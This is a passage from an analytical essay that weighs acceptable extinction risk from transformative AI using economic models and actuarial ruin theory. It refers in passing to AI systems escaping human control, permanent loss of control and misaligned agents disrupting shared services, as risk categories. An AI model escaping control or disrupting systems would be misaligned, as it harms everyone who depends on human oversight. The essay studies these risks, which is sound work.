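| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones also has a version in which the danger builds up while the AI runs. Consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and each year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The planner should keep the AI running as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. At first it is, because a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, so a 1 percent risk is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the planner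 stops when it reaches ten times consumption. With log utility that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of extinction of 33 percent. With γ at 2 it takes four and a half years, during which consumption rises 57 percent and the total risk reaches 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent of consumption from the start, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says that both annual risks are made up.

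The choice of γ therefore matters about as much as the danger itself. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because log utility (γ = 1) implies that any chance of survival above zero is enough to justify gambling for infinite wealth, which few people would accept. The right value may also differ between people. A poor person gains much more from a given rise in income than a rich person does, and so has more reason to gamble.

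In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how late extinction would have to come for a planner to prefer transformative AI to a world without it. In their model, AI takes over economic decisions, growth jumps from 1.75 to as much as 30 percent a year, and everyone dies T years later with certainty. A planner with a 3 percent annual discount rate would accept this if T is at least 42 years with log utility, or 196 years with γ at 1.5, a value they consider realistic. At that discount rate, the years after year 196 carry about 0.3 percent of the total weight, so requiring a 196-year delay amounts to accepting an immediate extinction risk of about 0.3 percent.

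This is far stricter than Jones, mainly because Growiec and Prettner scale utility differently. Their dates imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. With γ at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. On this scale, people have almost nothing left to gain, so almost no risk is worth taking. Jones's scale is easier to defend because it is based on real choices people make about danger. Growiec and Prettner themselves advise caution. In both their formula and Jones's, the extinction risk humanity should accept depends on a number that describes how people spread consumption over their lives, and nobody knows whether the two are related.

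### Longer lives

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so the limit at γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when AI also halves the death rate. Longer lives account for nearly all of the higher limit. By Jones's formula, they would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if the economy grew no faster than usual.

Evan Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent. A planner with γ at 2 or more would reject a 10 percent risk if AI only made people richer, but would accept it if AI also doubled lifespans.

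Caring more about the future can lower or raise the limit, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. If AI does lengthen lives, the lower rate raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the result with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting accepts a risk of up to 50 percent.

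Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people feel the first is worse. Counting it as worse would lower all these limits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longevity furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If d is the risk of extinction, building it would lengthen the average life when (1 − d) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

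The 97 percent figure gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year lowers the limit to about 44 percent. The 97 percent figure also assumes that people value each extra year equally, though Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

Bostrom's larger assumption is that only people alive today count, and only through the length and quality of their own lives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and another commenter said that the choice of framework determined the answer. Bostrom replied that this was one component of a sensible moral view and not a final verdict. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that a society that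 cares whether future generations exist can't use 97 percent as its ruin tolerance.

Bostrom's treatment of delay is more useful, because the choice is rarely between building superintelligence now and never building it. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. During the wait, 2.5 percent of the people alive die each year. Without discounting, the best delay is 9.4 years, after which the risk at launch is about 19 percent. With the same rate of progress and an initial risk of 20 percent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting only eight months, since the risk is already close to the point where more people would die during another year of waiting than the lower risk would save.

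Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before wide deployment. A badly timed pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes or letting computing power build up for a sudden leap later. The case for speed would weaken considerably if narrower AI or ordinary medicine slowed ageing, because fewer people would then die waiting for transformative AI.

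### Paying for a lower risk

All these limits are calculated as if the danger were fixed or fell on its own. A risk can pass the planner's test and still be unjustified if money could have reduced it cheaply. For example, a developer that could cut a 4 percent risk to 1 percent for a modest sum can't justify the 4 percent because the limit is 4.9 percent.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI and asks what a lower risk is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year of GDP per person. As a rough comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3 percent of the population, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right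 amount.

The full model starts with a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk only to about 0.67 percent. The reduction is worth that much because a life is worth far more than a year's consumption. This result gives no weight to future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP.

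Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. This conclusion is better supported than their extinction dates, since Jones reaches it with ordinary values of life. Its weak point is how well the spending works. Jones had no data on this, so he tried the full range from useless to almost completely effective. If nobody knows how to turn money into safety, a planner should presumably pay to find out before committing a tenth of the economy.

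### Whether faster progress can lower the risk

Jones's 2023 models and those of Growiec and Prettner treat a world without advanced AI as safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that halting technological development is dangerous if a risky technology already exists. A world that stopped today would keep its nuclear weapons and never invent better defences against engineered diseases.

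They distinguish state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Faster progress lowers state risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer, and richer people give up more consumption for safety, for the same reason that Jones's planner eventually switches the AI off. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth makes it fall sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes Aschenbrenner's earlier solo version of the argument, in which growth can be worthwhile despite temporarily raising the annual risk, because it leaves fewer dangerous years ahead.

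Suppose humanity must pass through a 40-year stage with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 18 percent. If progress goes twice as fast and the annual risk stays the same, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk falls to 9.5 percent. But if the danger comes from experiments, and doubling the speed means running twice as many each year, the annual risk also doubles and the total is 18 percent again. If haste also makes each experiment more dangerous, so that the annual risk quadruples to 2 percent, the total rises to 33 percent.

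Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept all of this. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they say that faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The growth rate that minimises total risk may then be modest, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also make an exception for extreme policy failures, in which a richer society doesn't buy the safety it wants.

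The 2024 argument concerns an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, so that defences speed up along with dangers. A race to build transformative AI speeds up one dangerous technology. If safety research needs calendar time, as it does when researchers must observe a model for months before trusting it, doubling the pace of capability gains halves the safety research that can be done for each step. The 2024 argument is therefore a good one against permanent stagnation, and it supports faster work on vaccines or AI safety, but it gives much less support to faster AI development unless safety keeps up.

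### What happens when the choice comes round again

The planner's rule judges one gamble, but AI developers will probably face many, each offering a further gain for a further risk. Suppose a planner accepts a series of gambles, each at the highest risk the rule allows. The chance of surviving the first is the old utility divided by the new, u₀/u₁. For the second it is u₁/u₂, and so on. In the product of all these chances the middle terms cancel, leaving a simple result for n gambles:

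chance of surviving them all = u₀/uₙ

With log utility, each 55-fold rise in consumption adds 4 units of utility. A planner who starts at 6 has a 60 percent chance of surviving the first such gamble, a 13 percent chance of surviving ten, and a 1.5 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Each gamble is worth taking by the planner's own standard, but taking a hundred makes ruin nearly certain. With γ at 2, utility never exceeds 7, so the planner demands better odds as less remains to be gained, and the chance of surviving any number of gambles never falls below 6/7.

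That protection works only if the planner keeps the same scale throughout. If people get used to their new wealth, score their lives at 6 again and hope for 7 again, they may accept another 1/7 chance of ruin each time. After fifteen rounds, the total chance is 90 percent. A regulator who applies the same percentage limit to every new model makes the same mistake, because the limit should shrink as the remaining gains do.

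### Owners who choose certain ruin

Actuaries have known since the 1950s that a sensible owner may prefer a policy that leads to certain ruin. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti pointed out that an insurer that cares only about avoiding ruin should let its surplus grow forever and never pay its owners anything. He suggested that insurers instead maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay before ruin, giving less weight to later dividends.

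In de Finetti's model, the insurer gains or loses one unit each period. The best policy is a barrier strategy: pay out everything above a fixed level and nothing below it. The surplus then never rises above that level, so a long enough run of losses will ruin the company, and such a run is bound to happen eventually.

Suppose an insurer has a surplus of 5 units and each year gains one with probability 60 percent or loses one with probability 40 percent. If it never pays a dividend, its chance of ever being ruined is about 9 percent. If its owners count each year's delay as a 5 percent loss of value, their best policy is to take out 3 units immediately and then every gain that would push the surplus above 2. Under that policy ruin is certain, and it comes after about 21 years on average.

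The owners are acting rationally, since they lose at most the capital they left in the company, while the policyholders lose whatever the company can't pay. The owners of an AI developer are in much the same position if a failure costs other people more than the company is worth. A total loss would kill the owners too, but even then they would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

A developer could also treat safety improvements the way an insurer treats surplus above De Finetti's barrier, which it pays out as dividends. If the developer uses every improvement in its safeguards to release a more capable model at the same level of danger, its hazard rate never falls, so catastrophe is certain in the long run, however good the safeguards become.

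The Kelly rule gives the opposite advice. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what fraction of their wealth gamblers should stake on a favourable bet to make that wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. That fraction maximises the average logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who follows the rule never stakes everything on a bet that could lose the whole stake.

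The venture from the opening section gains 20 percent each year with probability 95 percent and otherwise loses everything invested in it. Kelly's formula gives a yearly stake of 0.95 − 0.05/0.2, or 70 percent of one's wealth, with the rest kept out of the venture. A typical investor who follows this rule has about 25 times the original money after fifty years. Staking everything each year gives a higher average wealth after fifty years, but also a 92 percent chance of having nothing.

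Kelly's rule and Jones's most permissive planner both use logarithms, but Kelly's rule values ruin at minus infinity, while Jones's planner values extinction at zero. That is only 6 units below life today, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Using a logarithm therefore doesn't determine how bad ruin is, which has to be decided separately.

Kelly's method also requires a stake that can be divided. A developer can approximate a partial stake by releasing a model to a few users first, if a failure at that stage would stay contained. But nobody can stake only 70 percent of humanity's survival on a system that could escape human control, so a loss would be total, and Kelly's rule excludes any bet that could lose everything.

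### Refusing ruin at any price

Taleb and colleagues also refuse this trade, arguing that ruin is infinitely bad and no gain can offset it. (The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is a related warning about losses whose distribution is unknown.) Their principle covers only harm that could spread through an entire system on which everyone depends. They would leave nuclear power on a modest scale to ordinary risk management, because a reactor accident does local damage. They would restrict genetically modified crops much more severely, because those could spread everywhere.

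A familiar objection to strong precaution, associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it forbids everything, since every action carries some risk. Taleb and colleagues answer that their principle doesn't apply to actions like crossing a road, which endangers one person and not the species. This answer doesn't cover very small chances of a total loss, such as the one in 50 million that physicists once gave as an upper bound for a particle collider. Unless the principle forbids the collider too, someone has to set a ruin tolerance, meaning a probability of ruin small enough to ignore.

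Delay is a harder case because it also carries a risk of ruin. A world that waits for safer AI remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. If ruin is infinitely bad, both options are infinitely bad, and we can't use the principle to choose between them. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring such background risk as a common error in the field. If these other risks had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without AI, so an AI catastrophe would shorten its expected future by about 1,000 years rather than by an infinite amount.

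We can repair the principle by choosing the option with the lowest total probability of ruin and using the gains only to break ties. It then forbids much less, but it still favours patience about AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) analyses such a choice and concludes that humanity should wait until another year of safety progress would reduce the AI risk by no more than other dangers add in that year. Suppose AI carries a 5 percent risk of extinction today, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers carry a risk of 0.05 percent a year that successful AI would remove. Waiting one year then removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.05. Waiting continues to reduce the total risk for about 22 years, until the AI risk is down to roughly 0.5 percent.

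With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom would launch at a 19 percent risk. His threshold differs because he counts every death from old age during the wait as ruin, so a year's delay means losing 2.5 percent of the people alive. If only the end of humanity counts, the loss from the same delay is 0.05 percent, fifty times less.

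## Calculating the probability of ruin, with moderate and with extreme losses

Once a decision-maker has chosen a ruin tolerance, the capital needed to meet it depends mostly on how large the rare losses can be. An insurer that wants to cut its chance of ruin from one in 200 to one in a million needs less than three times the capital if claims are moderate, but may need 5,000 times the capital if a single claim can be enormous. If one event can take everything, no amount of capital is enough.

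### The model in symbols

In the Cramér-Lundberg model, an insurer's surplus after t months is

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N)

Here u is the starting capital, c is the premium income per month, N is the number of claims so far, and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes. Claims follow a Poisson process with a constant average rate of λ a month, so a quiet spell doesn't change how likely the next claim is. Claim sizes are drawn independently from one distribution with mean μ, so claims are expected to total λμ a month.

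The safety loading, θ, is the fraction by which premiums exceed expected claims:

c = (1 + θ)λμ

Over a long period, average claims per month settle close to λμ, so the surplus drifts by about θλμ a month. If θ is negative, the surplus sinks and ruin is certain, however much capital the insurer starts with. Ruin is also certain if θ is zero, as *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* points out, because a surplus that fluctuates with no drift eventually falls below every level. Premiums therefore have to exceed expected claims, a requirement actuaries call the net profit condition.

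Even when premiums exceed expected claims, ruin can be likely. An insurer that starts with no capital has a ruin probability of 1/(1 + θ), whatever the distribution of claims. With a loading θ of 0.25, this is 80 percent. Starting with more capital lowers the probability, and the adjustment coefficient measures how quickly it falls as capital increases.

### The adjustment coefficient and Lundberg's bound

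The adjustment coefficient, R, is the positive number that solves

λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR

where E stands for the average over all possible claims. The equation looks arbitrary until one follows the quantity e^(−RU) over time. It is close to zero when the surplus is large, equals 1 when the surplus is zero, and exceeds 1 when the surplus is negative. Premiums push it down and claims push it up. R is the one value at which the two effects cancel, so that the average of e^(−RU) stays where it started, at e^(−Ru). Since the quantity is above 1 whenever ruin occurs, ruin can't be more likely than e^(−Ru), or the average would be too high. This gives Lundberg's bound on the ruin probability ψ(u):

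ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

A larger R means that each unit of capital buys more safety. The bound halves with every extra 0.69/R of capital.

For a worked example, let the insurer receive one claim a month on average and measure all money in average claims, so that λ and μ are both 1. With a loading of 0.25, premium income is 1.25 a month. Suppose that claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, under which the chance that a claim exceeds x is e^(−x). For this case *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives R as (c − λμ)/(μc), which is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. An exact formula also exists:

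ψ(u) = 0.8e^(−0.2u)

Limiting the ruin probability to 0.5 percent requires capital of about 25 average claims, and limiting it to one in a million requires about 68. Each tenfold cut in the probability requires another 11.5 average claims of capital, so a limit 5,000 times stricter takes only 2.7 times the capital.

Prices matter as much as capital. If competition forced the loading down from 0.25 to 0.1, R would fall to 0.09, and meeting the 0.5 percent tolerance would require 57 units of capital instead of 25.

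In this example, ruin usually comes slowly. In the typical run of bad luck that leads to it, which follows from the same mathematics as R, claims arrive 25 percent more often than usual and are 25 percent larger. The insurer then loses about 0.31 units a month, so a capital of 25 lasts about 80 months. Managers who watched their accounts would have years to raise prices or find new investors, although the model doesn't include such responses.

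### When one claim can outweigh all the others

Now keep the average claim, the claim rate and the premium the same, and change only the distribution. Let the chance that a claim exceeds x be

P(X > x) = (1 + x)^(−2)

This is a Pareto-type tail. Most of the time it looks safer than the exponential distribution. The median claim is 0.41 instead of 0.69, and claims above any given size up to about 2.5 are less common. Under both distributions, 92 percent of claims are below 2.5. But the Pareto tail gives a claim about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 100, while under the exponential distribution we would not expect such a claim in the lifetime of the universe.

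No adjustment coefficient exists for these claims, because the average of e^(RX) is infinite for every positive R, so Lundberg's bound is unavailable. Actuaries use a different formula for large amounts of capital, which *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) sets beside the exponential one:

ψ(u) ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × (the area under P(X > x) from u onwards)

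In the example, the fraction is 1/0.25, or 4, and the area is 1/(1 + u), so the ruin probability is about 4/(1 + u). This approximation improves as u grows. It is useless for small u, giving 400 percent at zero capital, and is still slightly too low at u = 800.

| Ruin tolerance | Capital needed, exponential claims | Capital needed, Pareto-type claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 25 | about 800 |
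| 1 in 10,000 | 45 | about 40,000 |
| 1 in a million | 68 | about 4 million |

The capital needed grows with the logarithm of the tolerance's strictness when claims are exponential, but in direct proportion to it with this Pareto tail, so a tolerance 5,000 times stricter requires 5,000 times the capital. To meet the one-in-a-million tolerance, an insurer whose average claim is €10,000 would need €680,000 with exponential claims and €40 billion with the Pareto tail.

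The 4 in the formula is the average number of times the surplus falls to a new low before it climbs away for good. After each new low, the chance that it will ever go lower is 80 percent. Ruin occurs if the drops from one low to the next add up to more than u. *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes* (Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller, 2004) gives the exact sum for the probability of ruin. For the Pareto-type claims, each drop has a chance of 1/(1 + u) of exceeding u by itself. Multiplying this by four gives 4/(1 + u), which ignores the possibility that several smaller drops together ruin the insurer.

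For heavy tails of this kind, that is very nearly true. Mathematicians call a distribution subexponential if, for very large x,

P(X₁ + … + X_n > x) ≈ n × P(X > x)

The right-hand side is also roughly the chance that the largest of the n claims exceeds x, so a huge total almost always contains one huge claim. With exponential claims, by contrast, two together are 21 times as likely to exceed 20 as one is alone, because two fairly large claims produce that total much more often than one giant claim and one ordinary claim do.

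Embrechts and Veraverbeke, building on work by Pakes from 1975, proved the general version of the heavy-tailed ruin formula in 1982, which holds whenever the drops are subexponential. According to *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021), actuaries use subexponential distributions for earthquakes, storms, terrorist attacks and even car claims, though car claims have a much lighter tail than the Pareto tail used here.

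When claims are heavy-tailed, ruin comes with little warning, because the surplus usually behaves normally until a single claim exceeds it. That claim also tends to exceed the surplus by a lot, so the people with claims on the insurer would lose heavily too. A Pareto-type claim larger than 800 exceeds that amount by another 800 on average, whereas an exponential claim that ruins an insurer exceeds the surplus by an average of only 1.

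All these figures are for ruin at any time in the future. Over a single year, the heavy-tailed insurer needs far less capital, because only about 12 claims arrive and its chance of ruin is roughly 12/(1 + u)². It needs about 50 for a 0.5 percent tolerance and about 3,500 for a tolerance of one in a million, so the stricter tolerance still requires some 70 times as much capital.

### Small claims that arrive together

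A loss can also have a heavy tail when no individual claim does. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* considers an insurer whose claims sometimes arrive in clusters, as when a hailstorm damages thousands of cars at once. In the model, time jumps forward at random, so that weeks or years of claims arrive on the same day, and runs slowly between jumps, so that expected claims and the fair premium stay the same. But clustering lowers the adjustment coefficient when one still exists, and none exists if the jumps have a heavy tail.

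In one case in the paper, nine tenths of the exponential claims used above arrive as usual and the rest come in clusters. If the size of the jumps has the same tail exponent as the Pareto-type claims, and the loading is again 0.25, the paper's formula gives a ruin probability of about 0.01/u for large u. A one-in-a-million tolerance then requires capital of about 10,000, compared with 68 without clusters. But the clusters add almost nothing to the 25 units needed for a tolerance of 0.5 percent, so an insurer could comfortably pass a one-in-200 test and learn almost nothing about its one-in-a-million risk.

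### Losses with no finite average

With a still heavier tail, the net profit condition cannot hold. Suppose that the chance of a claim above x is 1/(1 + x). Paying the part of each claim between 100 and 1,000 units costs 2.3 units on average. Paying the part between 1,000 and 10,000 costs another 2.3, as does every tenfold range after that. The average claim is therefore infinite, so no premium can exceed it, and ruin is certain at any price and with any amount of capital.

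The same is true of any Pareto tail whose exponent is 1 or less, where the exponent α means that the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Such tails turn up often in real data. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of α from many studies:

- 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents, and the same for cyber losses
- 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses
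- about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta
- below 1 for deaths in pandemics
- below 1 for operational losses (such as fraud and system failures) in six of eight lines of banking business, although only two of the six were clearly below 1 statistically

Chen and Wang accept that no real loss can have an infinite average, because the world contains a finite amount of money. But they argue that models with an infinite average often fit the data better, and that capping losses can produce results that depend on the cap. For example, if the tail has α = 0.74, the average claim is about 19 units when each claim is capped at 1,000 units, and about 136 when the cap is a million. The fair premium rises sevenfold because of an assumption about the largest possible loss, which can't be determined from past claims.

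The 0.74 comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, a recent study of cyberattacks. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that had hit several organisations at once. They measured size by the number of victims, since the claims didn't show full economic losses. An event ten times larger was 5.5 times rarer. Extrapolating from this, they expect a loss of about $200 billion roughly once in 206 years, which they find reassuring because insurers have survived natural disasters on that scale.

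The slope estimated by Henderson and colleagues is less reassuring. If events ten times larger are only 5.5 times rarer, each tenfold range of sizes contributes 1.8 times as much expected loss as the range below it, and most of the expected loss comes from events larger than any yet seen. The 206-year estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across the resampled data. Two distributions with thinner tails fitted about as well, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that damage may limit itself, as when companies that heard about the 2017 NotPetya attack switched off their computers before it reached them. It is therefore still unclear whether cyber losses have a finite average.

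Pooling, the insurer's main tool, can make matters worse when losses have an infinite average. It normally works because independent losses average out. With exponential losses of mean 1, a firm that bears its own loss has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of paying more than 10. If two firms split their losses equally, that chance falls to about 1 in 23 million for each. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite average, pooling has the opposite effect at every level of capital. For example, if losses exceed x with probability 1/x, a firm on its own has a 10 percent chance of paying more than 10, and splitting losses equally with another firm raises that chance to 11.5 percent.

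Each member of a pool pays less when its own disaster comes, but it also pays for everyone else's. With moderate losses, the first effect is stronger. With infinite-mean losses, a share of another member's disaster is still large enough to ruin a firm, so pooling mainly exposes each member to more disasters that could ruin it. In a pool of 100 firms with α = 0.74, a member's share of the losses would exceed a given very large sum about three times as often as its own loss would without pooling.

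Chen and colleagues also proved that this complete reversal can't happen if the average loss is finite. Real losses are capped, so their average is finite, but the reversal can still hold over the range that matters, depending on where the cap applies. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) explains that the result holds if the cap applies to what a member pays after pooling, as it does for a company that can lose no more than it owns, but may fail if the cap applies to each loss before pooling. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reviews work that extends the reversal to pools whose members face different Pareto tails.

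### A loss that no capital covers

Every case so far concerns losses that money could pay if there were enough of it. Now add a total loss to the model. It occurs at a fixed rate of h a year, independently of ordinary claims, and it ends everything whatever the surplus is at the time. Over T years, the insurer survives only if it escapes both dangers, so

P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − ψ) × e^(−hT)

where ψ is now the chance of ordinary ruin within T years. Unlimited capital would reduce ψ to zero, and the ruin probability would still be 1 − e^(−hT). That is a floor. Suppose a regulator sets a tolerance of 1 percent over ten years for an insurer with the exponential claims of the first example. The figures below use the chance of ever being ruined by claims, which slightly overstates the ten-year risk.

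| Chance of total loss per year | Floor over ten years | Capital that keeps the total within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22 |
| 0.05 percent | 0.5% | 25 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.995% | 48 |
| 0.2 percent | 2.0% | No amount is enough |

As h rises, a little extra capital is enough to offset it at first. Later it takes much more, and eventually no amount is enough and only lowering h helps.

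The insurance literature places such losses outside the market. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the 1982 criteria associated with Berliner, which insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk. One criterion requires the maximum possible loss to be bounded, and human extinction does not meet it.

A total loss may begin as an ordinary incident that spreads. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a milder version, in which several firms' AI agents use the same software service and an agent that disrupts it causes losses for all of them. If each incident has a probability s of spreading, the wider losses arrive at s times the rate of incidents. The same arithmetic applies to total losses, so halving either the rate of incidents or s halves h. Better ways to shut a model down, for instance, could reduce s.

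Safety research might reduce the risk of total loss in the same way that capital reduces the risk of ruin from moderate claims. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, each equal addition to safety knowledge divides the risk by the same factor. Cutting the hazard h from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent would then take as much new knowledge as cutting it from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. But Gan assumes this exponential relationship for research, whereas Lundberg's result for claims is a theorem. If the last few ways for an AI system to fail are much harder to find than the first few, the hazard would fall more slowly, as ruin probability does when claims have a heavy tail.

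### Which AI harms resemble which case

AI losses don't yet have a record long enough to fit a tail, so the following matches are analogies.

| AI harm | Closest case | What more capital does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine mistakes by separate systems, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy | Moderate claims | Cuts the ruin probability exponentially |
| Large lawsuits, or a fault in a model that thousands of firms use | Heavy tail or clusters | Cuts it slowly |
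| AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pandemics | Possibly an infinite average | Delays ruin, unless something limits the losses |
| Human extinction or permanent loss of control | Total loss | Nothing, below the floor |

Harms may be moving down this table. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trace the public record from 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy, to 2025, when a solar company sued Google, alleging that AI-generated claims had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful death suits have followed. Trout and colleagues warn that AI losses could become heavy-tailed if insurers and developers do little to control the extremes. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, among which they include AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss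 of control.

A pandemic and a permanent loss of control belong in different rows because the survivors of a pandemic could rebuild. A reserve fund or a state guarantee can therefore be worth having for a pandemic, but it helps against a permanent loss of control only through whatever prevention it pays for.

### Where AI breaks the model's assumptions

The Cramér-Lundberg model assumes that claims are independent, that they arrive at a constant rate, and that premium income has nothing to do with how dangerous the business is. AI violates all three assumptions, mostly in ways that make ruin more likely than the formulas suggest. (The model also takes the distribution of claims as known, which is a separate difficulty.)

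Independence fails because so many systems share the same parts. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Employees also make mistakes, they note, but no update changes how a whole workforce thinks on the same day. A flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of small claims at once, which would behave like a single large claim. Actuaries can model this, but they have to include it deliberately. *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* (2026) develops ruin formulas for catastrophes that set off cascades of follow-on claims. In a simulation in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), better information about the risk of individual AI agents didn't rescue an insurer whose premium formula left out common shocks and capital for extreme losses. The simulation used synthetic risk scores, but its result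 is what the clustering model would predict, since clustering leaves the expected loss unchanged.

The rate of claims isn't constant either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 reported AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of about 55 percent a year. Suppose each incident had a one-in-a-million chance of turning into a total loss. The chance of a total loss over ten years would be 0.36 percent if incidents stayed at 362 a year, and about 5 percent if they kept growing by 55 percent a year.

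Some of that growth must reflect wider use and more attention from journalists. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, because use grew much faster than incidents. This decline helps a company that buys insurance for a fixed amount of AI work, but for everyone else, ruin depends on the total number of incidents and how bad they can get. If a system becomes five times safer per task but does ten times as many tasks, it causes twice as many incidents.

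In the model, an insurer can collect more premiums without making storms worse. An AI developer usually earns more by releasing a more capable model or selling it more widely, and either can add to the danger. Wider sales of the same model are the milder case. If an insurer's premiums and number of claims both double, its chance of eventual ruin stays the same, though any ruin comes sooner. But if a developer doubles its revenue with a model whose failures each cost twice as much, its risk of ruin rises even though its safety loading is still 25 percent and its accounts look healthier. With a starting capital of 25, exponential claims, and no added capital, its ruin probability rises from 0.5 percent to more than 6 percent.

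The developer could correct that by doubling its capital along with its revenue, but extra capital doesn't protect it against a total loss. If doubling its activity also doubles h, a floor of 1 percent over ten years becomes 2 percent. Profit from the extra activity doesn't lower that floor unless the developer spends some of it on making each unit of activity safer.

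## When the loss distribution is unknown

Lundberg's formulas require a known claim rate and a known distribution of claim sizes. Insurers estimate both from past claims, but an AI developer has very few. An insurer that gets the distribution wrong can be heading for ruin while its accounts look sound, and extra capital protects it much less from this mistake than from an unlucky run of claims.

### Not knowing the claim rate

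Take again an insurer that measures money in average claims, collects 1.25 a month and expects to pay 1. Suppose its actuaries see a 95 percent chance that about 0.98 claims arrive each month and a 5 percent chance that 1.3 do. The weighted average is still 1, so on paper the safety loading is still 25 percent. But if the true rate is 1.3, expected claims exceed premiums and ruin is certain sooner or later. The overall ruin probability is therefore

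ψ(u) = 0.05 + 0.95 × ψ₀(u)

where ψ₀(u) is the ruin probability at the lower rate. Capital reduces only the second term. With exponential claims and 25 units of capital, the ruin probability is 5.4 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for an insurer that knows its rate is 1. With unlimited capital it is still 5 percent.

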